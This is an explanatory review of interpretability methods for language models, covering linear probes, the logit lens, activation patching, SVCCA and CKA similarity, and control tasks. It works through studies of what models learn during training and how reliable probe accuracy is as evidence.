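# Probing and patching the hidden states of language models

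## Hidden states, probes and patching

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. To do so, it turns each piece of the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises that vector many times before producing any output. The model learns to compute these vectors during training, and the numbers in them carry no labels. Researchers use probing and patching to find out what the vectors contain. In probing, they train a small separate model to predict a property of the text from the vectors, such as whether a word is a noun. In patching, they copy a vector from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes.

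Three studies used these methods for different purposes. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, compared a language model's vectors with those of separate models that label words by part of speech, meaning or topic, to find out what the language model learns early in training and what it learns late. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained classifiers on the vectors of four open language models to predict whether an answer the model had given was right. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, inserted a vector into a second prompt written to make the model put the vector's contents into words.

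### From text to hidden states

Text enters a model as tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study of a tool that shows non-experts the inside of a model. The vocabulary of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, has about 50,000 tokens. The model stores one vector for each token in a table, and it starts processing a text by looking up the vectors for the tokens in that text.

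Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation. Each layer has two parts. The attention part looks at the vectors of the current token and of all earlier tokens, computes how much weight each should get, and adds a weighted mixture of them to the current token's vector. The feedforward part then works on that one vector alone and adds its own output. If h(i, l) stands for the vector of token i after layer l, and if one leaves out some rescaling steps, the layer computes

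m = h(i, l−1) + Attention(h(1, l−1), …, h(i, l−1))

h(i, l) = m + Feedforward(m)

In "The Colosseum is in", attention can bring information about the Colosseum into the vector at "in", although the word itself has nothing to do with Rome. The vector at "Colosseum" cannot take up information from "in", because tokens cannot attend to later ones.

The vector h(i, l) is a hidden state, also called a representation or an activation. It is what the model has computed for one token at one layer. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, so it produces 480 hidden states of 1,600 numbers each for a ten-token sentence.

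Only the last layer's states lead directly to a prediction. The model multiplies such a state by an output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and gets one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With L for the last layer,

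probabilities for the next token = softmax(W · h(i, L))

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

Saphra and Lopez worked with an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads tokens one at a time and computes each hidden state from the current token and what it carried over from the previous step, so everything it retains of the earlier text has to fit into what it carries over. A transformer, the design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), can look back at every earlier token directly. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that a transformer therefore does not need to compress the whole context into a single state.

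### A linear probe and its score

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, defines a probe as a classifier that maps a model's intermediate states to some property of the input. Some papers call it a diagnostic classifier. The probe learns; the model under study stays fixed. In the linear version, the probe gives each of the d entries of the hidden state a weight, adds up the weighted entries and a constant b, and puts the sum through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

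p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For example, a hidden state might have two entries, 2 and −1, and the probe might have weights of 0.5 and 1 and a constant of 0.3. The sum is then 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3. The sigmoid turns this into 0.57, which is the probe's estimate of the probability that the property holds.

To find the weights for their error probes, Orgad and colleagues had a model answer a large number of questions in its own words. They compared each response with the known answer, labeled it 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and saved the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. (They used the output of the layer's feedforward part before it was added to the running total, and found no significant difference when they tried the running total instead.) They then used logistic regression, a standard fitting procedure, to find weights that give correct responses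 a high p and wrong ones a low p. For most of their datasets, they used 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 for testing. They held back a fifth of the training data as a validation set, which they used to choose the layer.

The held-out test matters because a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training examples. A good score on held-out examples rules this out, at least for examples of the same kind.

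Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Many prefer linear probes because they think a simple probe can only detect information that is easy to read from the state, whereas a large one may learn to compute the property itself. Belinkov also reports the opposite view, that researchers who want to measure the total information in a state should use the most complex probe available. With either kind, researchers have to choose the property in advance and find labelled examples of it, so a probe will not reveal a property that nobody thought to look for.

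Orgad and colleagues report their results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate as its threshold changes. AUC is also the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering. Suppose a probe scores two correct answers 0.9 and 0.6, and three wrong answers 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three wrong answers' scores, and the 0.6 is higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83.

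Accuracy depends on the threshold. The probe in this example classifies four of the five answers correctly with a threshold of 0.5, but only three with a threshold of 0.3. Accuracy can also overstate how well a detector separates right answers from wrong ones. A detector that labels every answer as wrong would be 60 percent accurate here, but its AUC would be 0.5 because it gives every answer the same score.

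### The logit lens

A probe needs labels and training. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs neither. It applies the model's own output step to a state from the middle of the stack, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

softmax(W · h(i, l)), for a layer l before the last

The logit lens can produce sensible output from an intermediate state because each transformer layer adds an update to the vector instead of replacing it. An intermediate state is therefore the final state minus the updates still to come. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting those remaining updates to zero and keeping only the rescaling step just before the output matrix. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state at "Tower" in a prompt about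 the Eiffel Tower decodes to "France" as the top token, with "Paris" third.

The method is less reliable than this example suggests. It works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and the small model OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. For a passage they ran through GPT-Neo-2.7B, nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21. The method fails partly because layers can encode the same feature in different ways, and the output matrix fits only the last layer's encoding. Their tuned lens converts each layer's states to that encoding, using a linear map and a constant shift learned separately for each layer. They train this correction to match the model's own final prediction, so it needs no human labels.

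Even a clean readout supports only limited conclusions. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

### Patching a state into another run

Probes and lenses leave the model's computation alone. Activation patching interferes with it, in three steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and save its hidden states.
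2. Run the model on a target prompt, but at one layer and one token position replace the hidden state with a saved one. The later layers then carry on as usual.
3. Compare the output with what the target prompt produces when nobody interferes.

Lincroft and colleagues use the target prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". When they copy the layer-20 state from "Tower" into the same layer of this prompt, the completion becomes "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first for that state. Plausibly, the state carries the landmark along with several facts about it, which the lens alone would not have shown, and the words "in the city of" in the target prompt select the city.

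Setting the hidden state at "Colosseum" to zero would be a cruder experiment, because the state may also encode that the sentence is in English and that it states a location, and zeroing would erase all of this at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. The experimenter chooses that difference. If the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" tests for the landmark, and patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" tests for the language. A patch reveals nothing about what the two prompts have in common.

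The direction of the copy matters as well. If a state from a run that gives the right answer restores that answer in a run that had lost it, the state was sufficient for the behaviour in that setting. Copying a state from the failing run into the working one tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy case that the two tests can disagree. Suppose the output needs both component A and component B. Restoring A alone achieves nothing, though damaging A alone breaks the behaviour. If either component would do, the results swap: restoring A works, and damaging A has no effect because B still carries the signal. Real transformers contain backup components of this second sort, so a patch that changes nothing is weak evidence that the patched component was idle. (How to measure the size of a patch's effect is a separate problem.)

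### Decoded, learned, used

Suppose a probe uses the hidden state at "cats" in "These cats live in that house" to classify the word as a noun, and is also accurate on held-out words. People have drawn at least three different conclusions from results like this, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest conclusion is that the property can be decoded from the state. The held-out score supports this directly.

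A stronger claim is that the state holds the property because of what the model learned. A high probe score is not enough to show this, because probes also do surprisingly well on models with random weights, as Belinkov reports from several studies. A random vector for "cats" still differs from a random vector for "live", so a probe can memorise which words are nouns. Saphra and Lopez report that random word vectors often beat the trained model's intermediate states once the probe has enough examples. To support a claim about learning, the probe therefore has to score higher on the trained model than in a comparison, such as one that uses the same network with random weights or a control task with arbitrary labels.

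The strongest conclusion one could draw from a successful probe is that the model uses the property when it produces its output. The probe's success doesn't establish this, because the probe and the model learn separately, and the model's later layers need not use the information the probe uses. Saphra and Lopez cite work on translation systems in which a classifier could often recover the right tense from the hidden states even though the system went on to produce the wrong one. Experiments that edit the states have had mixed results. Belinkov describes one in which adjusting the states with a probe's help improved a model's handling of subject–verb agreement, and another in which removing an easily decoded property did not necessarily hurt the model's predictions much. Patching is also an experiment of this kind, since researchers change a state and then examine the output.

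Patching does not always test whether the model uses the information in a hidden state, however. Ghandeharioun and colleagues move a state into a new prompt written to elicit a description, which tests only whether the model's later layers can decode something from it. They add that those layers may contribute information of their own, so even a correct description may include content that was not in the state.

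Saphra and Lopez's method fits this scheme least well, because they offer it as an alternative to probing classifiers. It is probing only in the broad sense of examining what a hidden state contains. The method uses a similarity score called SVCCA to measure how closely the language model's hidden states correspond to those of a tagger, a separate model that reads the text itself and learns to label its words. They reason that a language model that encodes parts of speech should have states resembling those of a model built to predict parts of speech. They also trained classifiers on the language model's states for comparison.

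## Saphra and Lopez compare a language model with taggers during training

Saphra and Lopez wanted to find out when during training a language model learns about part of speech, meaning class and topic. A probe score for a finished model doesn't show this.

Earlier studies had found part of speech in the lower layers of networks and meaning classes in higher ones. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) had found, mainly in image classifiers, that lower layers settle into their final form before higher ones. Saphra and Lopez therefore had some reason to expect that a language model would learn part of speech before meaning classes, provided both patterns carried over to language models.

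### The language model and the taggers

The language model was an LSTM with an embedding layer, which stores one vector per word, and two recurrent layers above it. Saphra and Lopez trained it for 50 epochs, or passes through the text, on 227 million tokens of English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. After each epoch, they ran the model on a test set and collected the hidden states of every layer.

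They also trained five taggers, each an LSTM with one recurrent layer. A tagger reads the same words as the language model but predicts the next word's tag instead of the next word. After "These cats", the language model should give a high probability to "live", and the part-of-speech tagger should give a high probability to "verb". Most classifier studies predict the tag of the word the model has just read. Saphra and Lopez chose the next word's tag because the language model's state at "cats" is used to predict what follows. They trained a second set of taggers on the current word's tag for comparison.

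| Tagger | Tags | Training text | Accuracy, next word | Accuracy, current word | Accuracy, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 17 | Wikipedia | 50% | 93% | 21% |
| Part of speech, fine | 36 | Groningen Meaning Bank | 51% | 95% | 14% |
| Meaning class, coarse | 14 | Groningen Meaning Bank | 55% | 91% | 22% |
| Meaning class, fine | 67 | Groningen Meaning Bank | 50% | 88% | 17% |
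| Topic | 100 | Wikipedia | 36% | 37% | 5% |

The meaning classes separate words that share a part of speech. A comma, for instance, gets one tag when it means "and" and another when it means "or". Each word's topic label is the name of the Wikipedia article it comes from, which is one of the 100 longest.

### How SVCCA computes its score

The fifth entry in the language model's hidden state has no particular connection to the fifth entry in a tagger's, so a similarity score has to compare two layers without pairing up their entries. SVCCA, the method of Raghu and colleagues, does this in three steps. First, one runs both networks on the same N tokens, writes their states as matrices A and B, with a row for each token and a column for each entry, and subtracts each column's mean.

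1. **Singular value decomposition (SVD).** SVD replaces the columns of a matrix with new columns. Each new column is a weighted sum of the old ones, no two of them correlate, and they come in order of how much variance they account for. One keeps the first few, enough to cover 99 percent of the variance, and discards the rest as probable noise.

2. **Canonical correlation analysis (CCA).** One looks for weights w on the columns of A and weights v on the columns of B that make the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. The quantity to maximize is

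   ρ = wᵀΣ_AB v / (√(wᵀΣ_AA w) · √(vᵀΣ_BB v))

   where Σ_AA and Σ_BB hold the covariances among the columns of each matrix, and Σ_AB holds the covariances between the columns of A and those of B. The maximum is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. One then looks for a second pair of weighted sums that do not correlate with the first pair, which gives ρ₂, and so on until the smaller matrix has no directions left.

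3. **Averaging.** With k pairs, the score is (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_k) / k.

A small example with four tokens and two entries per state shows what CCA adds to a comparison of single entries. Let A have the columns

a₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1) and a₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)

and let B have the columns

b₁ = (2, 0, 0, −2) and b₂ = (1, −1, −1, 1).

Each column already has a mean of zero, and the two columns within each matrix are uncorrelated. The SVD step discards nothing, because a₁ and a₂ each account for half of the variance in A, and b₂ accounts for a third of the variance in B.

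Columns a₁ and a₂ each have a correlation of 4 / (2 · √8), or 0.71, with b₁, and neither correlates with b₂. Neither column matches b₁ exactly, but their sum, a₁ + a₂, is (2, 0, 0, −2), which is b₁. The first canonical correlation is therefore 1, with w = (1, 1) and v = (1, 0). The only direction left in A is a₁ − a₂ = (0, 2, −2, 0), and its correlation with b₂ is 0. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and the score is 0.5 because A and B share one of their two directions.

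### A ceiling and a set of shuffled labels

The score can range from 0 to 1, but neither end is a realistic reference point for two trained networks. To find a practical ceiling, Saphra and Lopez trained a second language model with the same design, on the same text, but from different random starting weights. They compared the first model at each epoch with the fully trained second model. The similarity rose during training and levelled off near 0.64. A tagger should be no more similar to the first model than the second language model is.

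For the lower end, they retrained the taggers on randomly shuffled labels. These taggers could only memorize arbitrary assignments, but the similarity between their states and the language model's was still above zero. The researchers' explanation is that the text itself shapes a network's states, even when the labels are random. So a tagger's raw similarity score means little without the gap between it and the score of a counterpart trained on shuffled labels.

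They also found that two different layers of one language model were less similar than the same layer in two separately initialized models. They therefore compared recurrent layers only with recurrent layers, and embeddings only with embeddings.

### Part of speech comes early and topic late

In the recurrent layers, the language model's states were most similar to those of the coarse part-of-speech tagger and consistently less similar to those of the two meaning taggers. Similarity to the topic tagger was the lowest and took the longest to stabilize. It rose over time but was lower than similarity to the shuffled topic tagger.

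Saphra and Lopez suggest that early in training the language model drops the wider context that would identify a topic, because nearby words are more useful for predicting the next one. Later it retains more distant context. Because topic depends mostly on content words, they connect this with other researchers' finding that LSTMs retain nouns and other content words longer than words like "the" and "of".

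By contrast, the embedding layer's vectors were very similar to the taggers' embeddings at first and became less so during training. Saphra and Lopez interpret this to mean that some easy properties of words help with any language task, and that the language model gradually replaces them with properties more specific to predicting words. The first recurrent layer's similarity to every tagger fell at first and then rose. The second recurrent layer came close to its final form slightly before the first, whereas Raghu and colleagues had found that layers settled from the bottom up.

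Part of speech's lead over meaning is less certain than its lead over topic. The coarse part-of-speech tagger and the topic tagger learned from Wikipedia articles that were also in the language model's training text, while the other three taggers learned from a different corpus. Saphra and Lopez acknowledge that the shared text may raise the similarity to the language model. It can't explain why topic came last, but it might explain part of the gap between coarse part of speech and meaning. When the taggers labelled the current word instead of the next one, the coarse part-of-speech tagger's similarity dropped sharply and it lost its consistent lead. The fine part-of-speech tagger was then the most similar to the language model. It learned from the same corpus as the meaning taggers, so this is some evidence that part of speech still ranks above meaning in a fairer comparison.

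The topic score was below the shuffled control, so it is no evidence that the model encoded topic at all, and the claim that it learned topic late depends on the score's upward slope. The topic tagger was right only 36 percent of the time, so its states are a rather poor standard for how a model encodes topic.

### Are classifiers the wrong tool for studying training?

Saphra and Lopez trained diagnostic classifiers as a comparison. Each was a small network with a nonlinear step (a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zeros) before the softmax, a design from earlier work on translation. The classifiers' results stayed nearly flat across the 50 epochs, while the language model's predictions improved and its hidden states changed a good deal. Saphra and Lopez therefore concluded that classifiers are "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics".

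SVCCA was also much faster. Saphra and Lopez's classifier study took days because it needed a new classifier for every layer and epoch. With SVCCA, they trained each tagger once and compared it with all the saved states, which took hours.

The savings are real, but the conclusion about classifiers is too broad. *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence against it. Liu and colleagues reproduced the training of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns to fill in masked words. They saved about 62 checkpoints over a million updates, with extra ones near the beginning, and trained linear classifiers on each. The classifiers clearly improved over the course of training, and on tasks such as tagging parts of speech and recognizing names, 97 percent of the improvement came in the first 20 percent of training.

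Liu and colleagues also ran a pilot with nonlinear classifiers, and these scored far higher than the linear ones even on a RoBERTa with random weights. In some cases the score was almost the highest they saw. A classifier that does this well before training has no room to improve during it. The classifier that Saphra and Lopez used was nonlinear too, so its flat curve may be a result of that choice. (Saphra later co-authored a study with a related worry about verbalizers, language models that describe another model's hidden states in words.)

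The timing of the measurements is another possible cause. Saphra and Lopez took their first measurement after one epoch, when the LSTM had already received roughly 162,000 updates of 1,400 tokens each (40 sequences of 35 tokens). If part of speech became easy to decode during that epoch, even a good classifier would have produced a flat line.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives a recent example of this from 37 early checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 1B. A linear probe separated sentences with a morally loaded word ("She betrayed the woman") from neutral ones ("She greeted the woman") with 59 percent accuracy at step 0 and 94 percent at step 4,000. Its accuracy then stayed at about 95 percent until step 36,000. Without the first few checkpoints, this curve would look flat as well.

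A flat curve can also be correct, because a network can encode part of speech early, keep it, and go on changing in other ways. Saphra and Lopez see it as an advantage of SVCCA that its curves move when the classifiers' do not, but a score can move for reasons that have little to do with the property. Reblitz-Richardson ran into this problem when he added random noise to the hidden states and recorded how much it took to make the probe fail. That amount fell from 18.3 to 4.7 between steps 4,000 and 36,000, while accuracy hardly changed. Most of the fall came from changes in the overall size of the activations. Once he corrected for size, the values at the two steps were 13.8 and 15.0.

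The remaining objection to classifiers is that their accuracy can reach its limit early and then hide later changes. Accuracy can also move in a misleading direction. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that as OLMo-2-7B was trained, probes became worse at recovering a word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "run" for "ran"), even though their advantage over control probes, which learn arbitrary labels, grew. On Pythia-6.9B, accuracy for inflection (whether a noun is plural, for example) stayed high throughout training.

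Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, question a more basic assumption of such studies, that a rising probe score tracks the model's own learning of the property. They say nobody has independently validated it. The comparison with taggers depends on a similar assumption, since a language model could become more like a tagger for reasons other than learning the tags.

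### What a similarity score leaves out

A language model and a tagger can encode many of the same things besides the tags. When a sentence is about to end, for example, the language model needs to predict a full stop and the part-of-speech tagger needs to predict a punctuation tag, so both may encode that the end is near. This would raise the SVCCA score even if neither network represented nouns or verbs. The shuffled control removes only the similarity that arises without real labels. A tagger trained on real labels also learns whatever helps it predict them, and the score does not show which of this information the language model shares.

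The average can also obscure a property encoded in only a few directions. If CCA finds 200 pairs of directions, a perfect match on one pair adds only 0.005 to the score, even though a linear probe could easily read the property from that one direction.

Another limit of CCA is that a direction with almost no variance counts as much as one that dominates the layer. This is because the canonical correlations stay the same under any invertible linear map of A or B, even one that stretches some directions and mixes others. The same property lets CCA compare networks whose entries don't line up. Raghu and colleagues give an example in which layer A has 50 dimensions, and layers B and C each have those 50 plus 150 more. The additional dimensions are noise in B and useful information in C. CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C, although A captures everything useful in B and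 misses most of C.

The SVD step is meant to deal with this by removing the noise first, but it makes the score depend on the scale of the directions. In the four-token example, multiplying b₁ by 100 leaves the canonical correlations at 1 and 0. But b₂ now accounts for far less than 1 percent of the variance in B, so the SVD step discards it. Only the pair with correlation 1 remains, and the SVCCA score rises from 0.5 to 1, even though B contains the same information as before.

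The number of tokens also affects the correlations. With only two tokens, any two columns that are not constant correlate perfectly, positively or negatively. More generally, with N tokens, once a layer has N − 1 independent columns, some weighted sum of them reproduces any centered column, so every correlation CCA finds is perfect. For unrelated random data, the average squared canonical correlation is about D / (N − 1), where D is the width of the wider layer, so it falls gradually as N grows. With 200 entries and 1,000 tokens it is about 0.2, so unrelated layers typically show correlations around 0.4. Saphra and Lopez used a test set of 191,000 tokens. For a layer of 200 entries, chance correlations would then be about 0.03, which is too small to affect their comparisons much.

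Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives up some of CCA's invariance. For matrices with centered columns, its linear version is

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA is high when tokens that lie close together in one layer also lie close together in the other. Rotating a layer or multiplying all of it by one number makes no difference, but stretching a single direction does. In the example, AᵀB has the entries 4, 0, 4 and 0, and CKA is 32 / (√32 · √80), or 0.63.

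Because CKA is sensitive to scale, a few directions with high variance can dominate the result. Multiplying b₂ by 100 lowers CKA from 0.63 to about 0.0001. The column b₁ still equals a₁ + a₂, and a linear probe could still recover it from either matrix, but it now barely affects the score. CCA undervalues scale and CKA can overvalue it. Which is preferable depends on whether the network relies on the high-variance directions, which neither score measures.

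Researchers still use CKA to follow training. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses it to track how far a model's states move from their pretrained form during fine-tuning. The study also trains a linear probe on the frozen pretrained model to test whether it already encoded semantic roles (who did what to whom). Using both methods seems sensible, because CKA is a similarity score that measures how much the states changed, while the probe tests for a specific property.

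### The order of learning in transformers

Saphra and Lopez's LSTM is tiny by today's standards, and its result is now mainly of historical interest, but their broad picture has held up fairly well. Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa learned grammar quickly, facts and common sense more slowly, and reasoning hardly at all. On most of their tests of facts and common sense, the model needed more than half of its training to reach 97 percent of its best score. The order was much the same when they trained on news, stories or Wikipedia alone, and with larger or smaller amounts of text.

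They also ran a set of tests without a trained probe. These checked, for example, whether the model gave a higher probability to "Aaron broke the unicycle" than to "Aaron broken the unicycle". The model learned many of these grammatical contrasts early in training too.

The evidence is much weaker for a finer order in which syntax comes before meaning. Reblitz-Richardson tested four kinds of contrast on OLMo-2 1B and recorded the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over layers, reached 70 percent. He also trained a simple classifier whose only input was which words occurred in each sentence.

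| Contrast | Example | Accuracy from the words alone | Step at which the probe reached 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | "excellent food" or "terrible food" | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral sense in context | lied to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammaticality | "handed the finished report" or "handed finished the report" | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

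Syntax came last here. This doesn't directly contradict the LSTM result, because spotting a misplaced word is a different task from knowing that "cats" is a noun. The order in the table exactly follows the third column, with the probe succeeding earlier when the sentences are easier to tell apart by their words. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that you can't tell from onset times alone whether a model learns something late or whether it is just harder to detect. The gap between the last two rows is also uncertain, since the onset for moral sense in context varied from step 4,000 to step 7,000 depending on how he split the data. His probes averaged the hidden states over the whole sentence, which may have limited how well they did on the two harder tests.

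Wang and colleagues did not find a clean division between syntax and meaning either. They studied 12 properties at 19 checkpoints of two open Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained probes and also computed the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the hidden state, which is the direction in which a small change to the state would affect the loss most. They then measured how much of this gradient lay within the directions a probe used for each property, compared with a control probe. In the larger model, this share mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, out of 143,000, for part of speech, names and noun classes alike. By this measure, the gradient aligned most with word-level syntax and word-level meaning in the same early period. Wang and colleagues point out that this does not show that the model used either of them.

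Other recent studies suggest that when a model learns a linguistic property depends on how much it has to combine, whichever branch of linguistics the property belongs to. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) learned a shared set of features across several checkpoints of a model and tracked which ones appeared or faded. In Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, detectors for particular words and word pieces gave way to features for more abstract grammatical patterns. Relations between things in a text seem to take longer still. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) tested whether a linear probe could recover such relations and their types at nine checkpoints of OLMo-7B, and the scores were still rising at the last one. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used simple tasks and combinations of them, and found that skills emerged in a similar order across model families,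 though at different points in training.

These dates mostly refer to when a probe can decode something, and the model's own output can lag behind. To study subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M, Wang and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the upcoming verb should be singular or plural. The probe's advantage over the control rose fastest around step 297, while the model's own preference for grammatical sentences rose fastest around step 1,414. Part of the probe's success requires little information about the sentence, because a classifier that sees only the last word before the verb reaches 85 percent accuracy. The probe reached 93 percent, but only after about 1,000 steps.

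Conversely, information can outlast its most visible effect on the output. Early in training, the Pythia models' predictions moved towards plain word frequencies, coming closest at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one. The predictions then moved away as the models made more use of context, but word frequency remained as easy to decode as before.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) traces part of the delay in agreement to the output matrix, which turns the last hidden state into scores for the next token. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a probe could already recover the subject's number much better than the model's output expressed it. The study also combined hidden states from early in Pythia-1B's training with the output matrix from step 1,000. This lowered the loss by 1.50 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for the hidden states from step 256, and by 0.15 nats for those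 from step 512.

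## Checks on what a probe's accuracy means

A probe can score highly even if the model has not learned the property or does not use it. Researchers retrain the probe on meaningless labels to see how much it can memorize. They test whether the model uses the information by deleting it from the hidden states, or by copying hidden states between runs, and checking whether the model's predictions change.

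### Random labels for each word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes on ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers. Their data had 45 part-of-speech tags. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Cats" might be a determiner everywhere and "ran" a comma. This is a control task. To do well on it, a probe has to recognize the word from its hidden state and remember the arbitrary tag that goes with it. (If each occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat guessing on new sentences, and the task would measure nothing.)

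They then defined a probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

| Probe on ELMo's first recurrent layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
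| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probes gain 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 20 on the random ones, so most of their extra capacity goes into memorizing. (The classifiers whose accuracy stayed flat in Saphra and Lopez's study also had a hidden layer.) Dropout, which switches off random entries during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help here. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 helped while barely lowering accuracy on the real tags.

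A linear probe is not always the better choice. In a test of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe scored 89.0 percent and a probe with one hidden layer 92.3 percent. The larger probe had a selectivity of −0.7, but Hewitt and Liang accept that it may extract syntactic information that the simpler one cannot.

Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang compared layers. Several studies had found part of speech slightly easier to predict from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second. The linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2 percent against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses a word's identity as a shortcut for predicting its tag.

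A probe can have high selectivity on a layer that has not learned the property. Hewitt and Liang also ran an untrained recurrent network, which had learned nothing about context, on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe on its states had 96.3 percent accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property, which claims too much if "encodes" means that the layer learned it.

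A control task tests only for the shortcut it randomizes. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which a probe can't tell apart by position alone. The probes' AUC exceeded that of the second control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

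### Is the most accurate probe the best one?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the preference for simple probes. If the aim is to find out how much information a hidden state R gives about a tag T, the natural quantity is their mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the average number of bits needed to state the tag, and H(T | R) is the average number still needed by someone who knows the hidden state. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss on the correct tags cannot fall below it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower limit on the mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter limit. For English text and the multilingual version of BERT, a transformer that fills in masked words, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the probe's loss was 0.23 bits, so the hidden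 states supply at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag.

This definition makes the answer trivial. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same states, the states contain exactly as much. This would be true even of an untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and recommend that researchers define and measure how easily a probe can extract the information.

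One study compared BERT with fastText, which stores one fixed vector per word and ignores context. A perfect probe would never find less information in BERT's states than in fastText's vectors, because BERT's states also identify the word. But real probes trained on limited data found more information about part of speech in BERT for only five of eleven languages. In English, BERT added 0.16 bits over fastText.

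They also criticize the control task. It gives every occurrence of "love" the same tag, though the word can be a noun or a verb, so a lookup table would solve it. They see no reason to penalize a probe for memorizing, since learning a language includes memorizing words. They are right if the goal is to measure the total information, I(T; R). But Hewitt and Liang were asking how much the probe contributed, which is harder to answer with a bigger probe.

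*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representations are equivalent controls. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a score on random labels reflects only the probe. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech tags. By that measure, it would be the least selective probe in the study, but the other experiments suggested the opposite.

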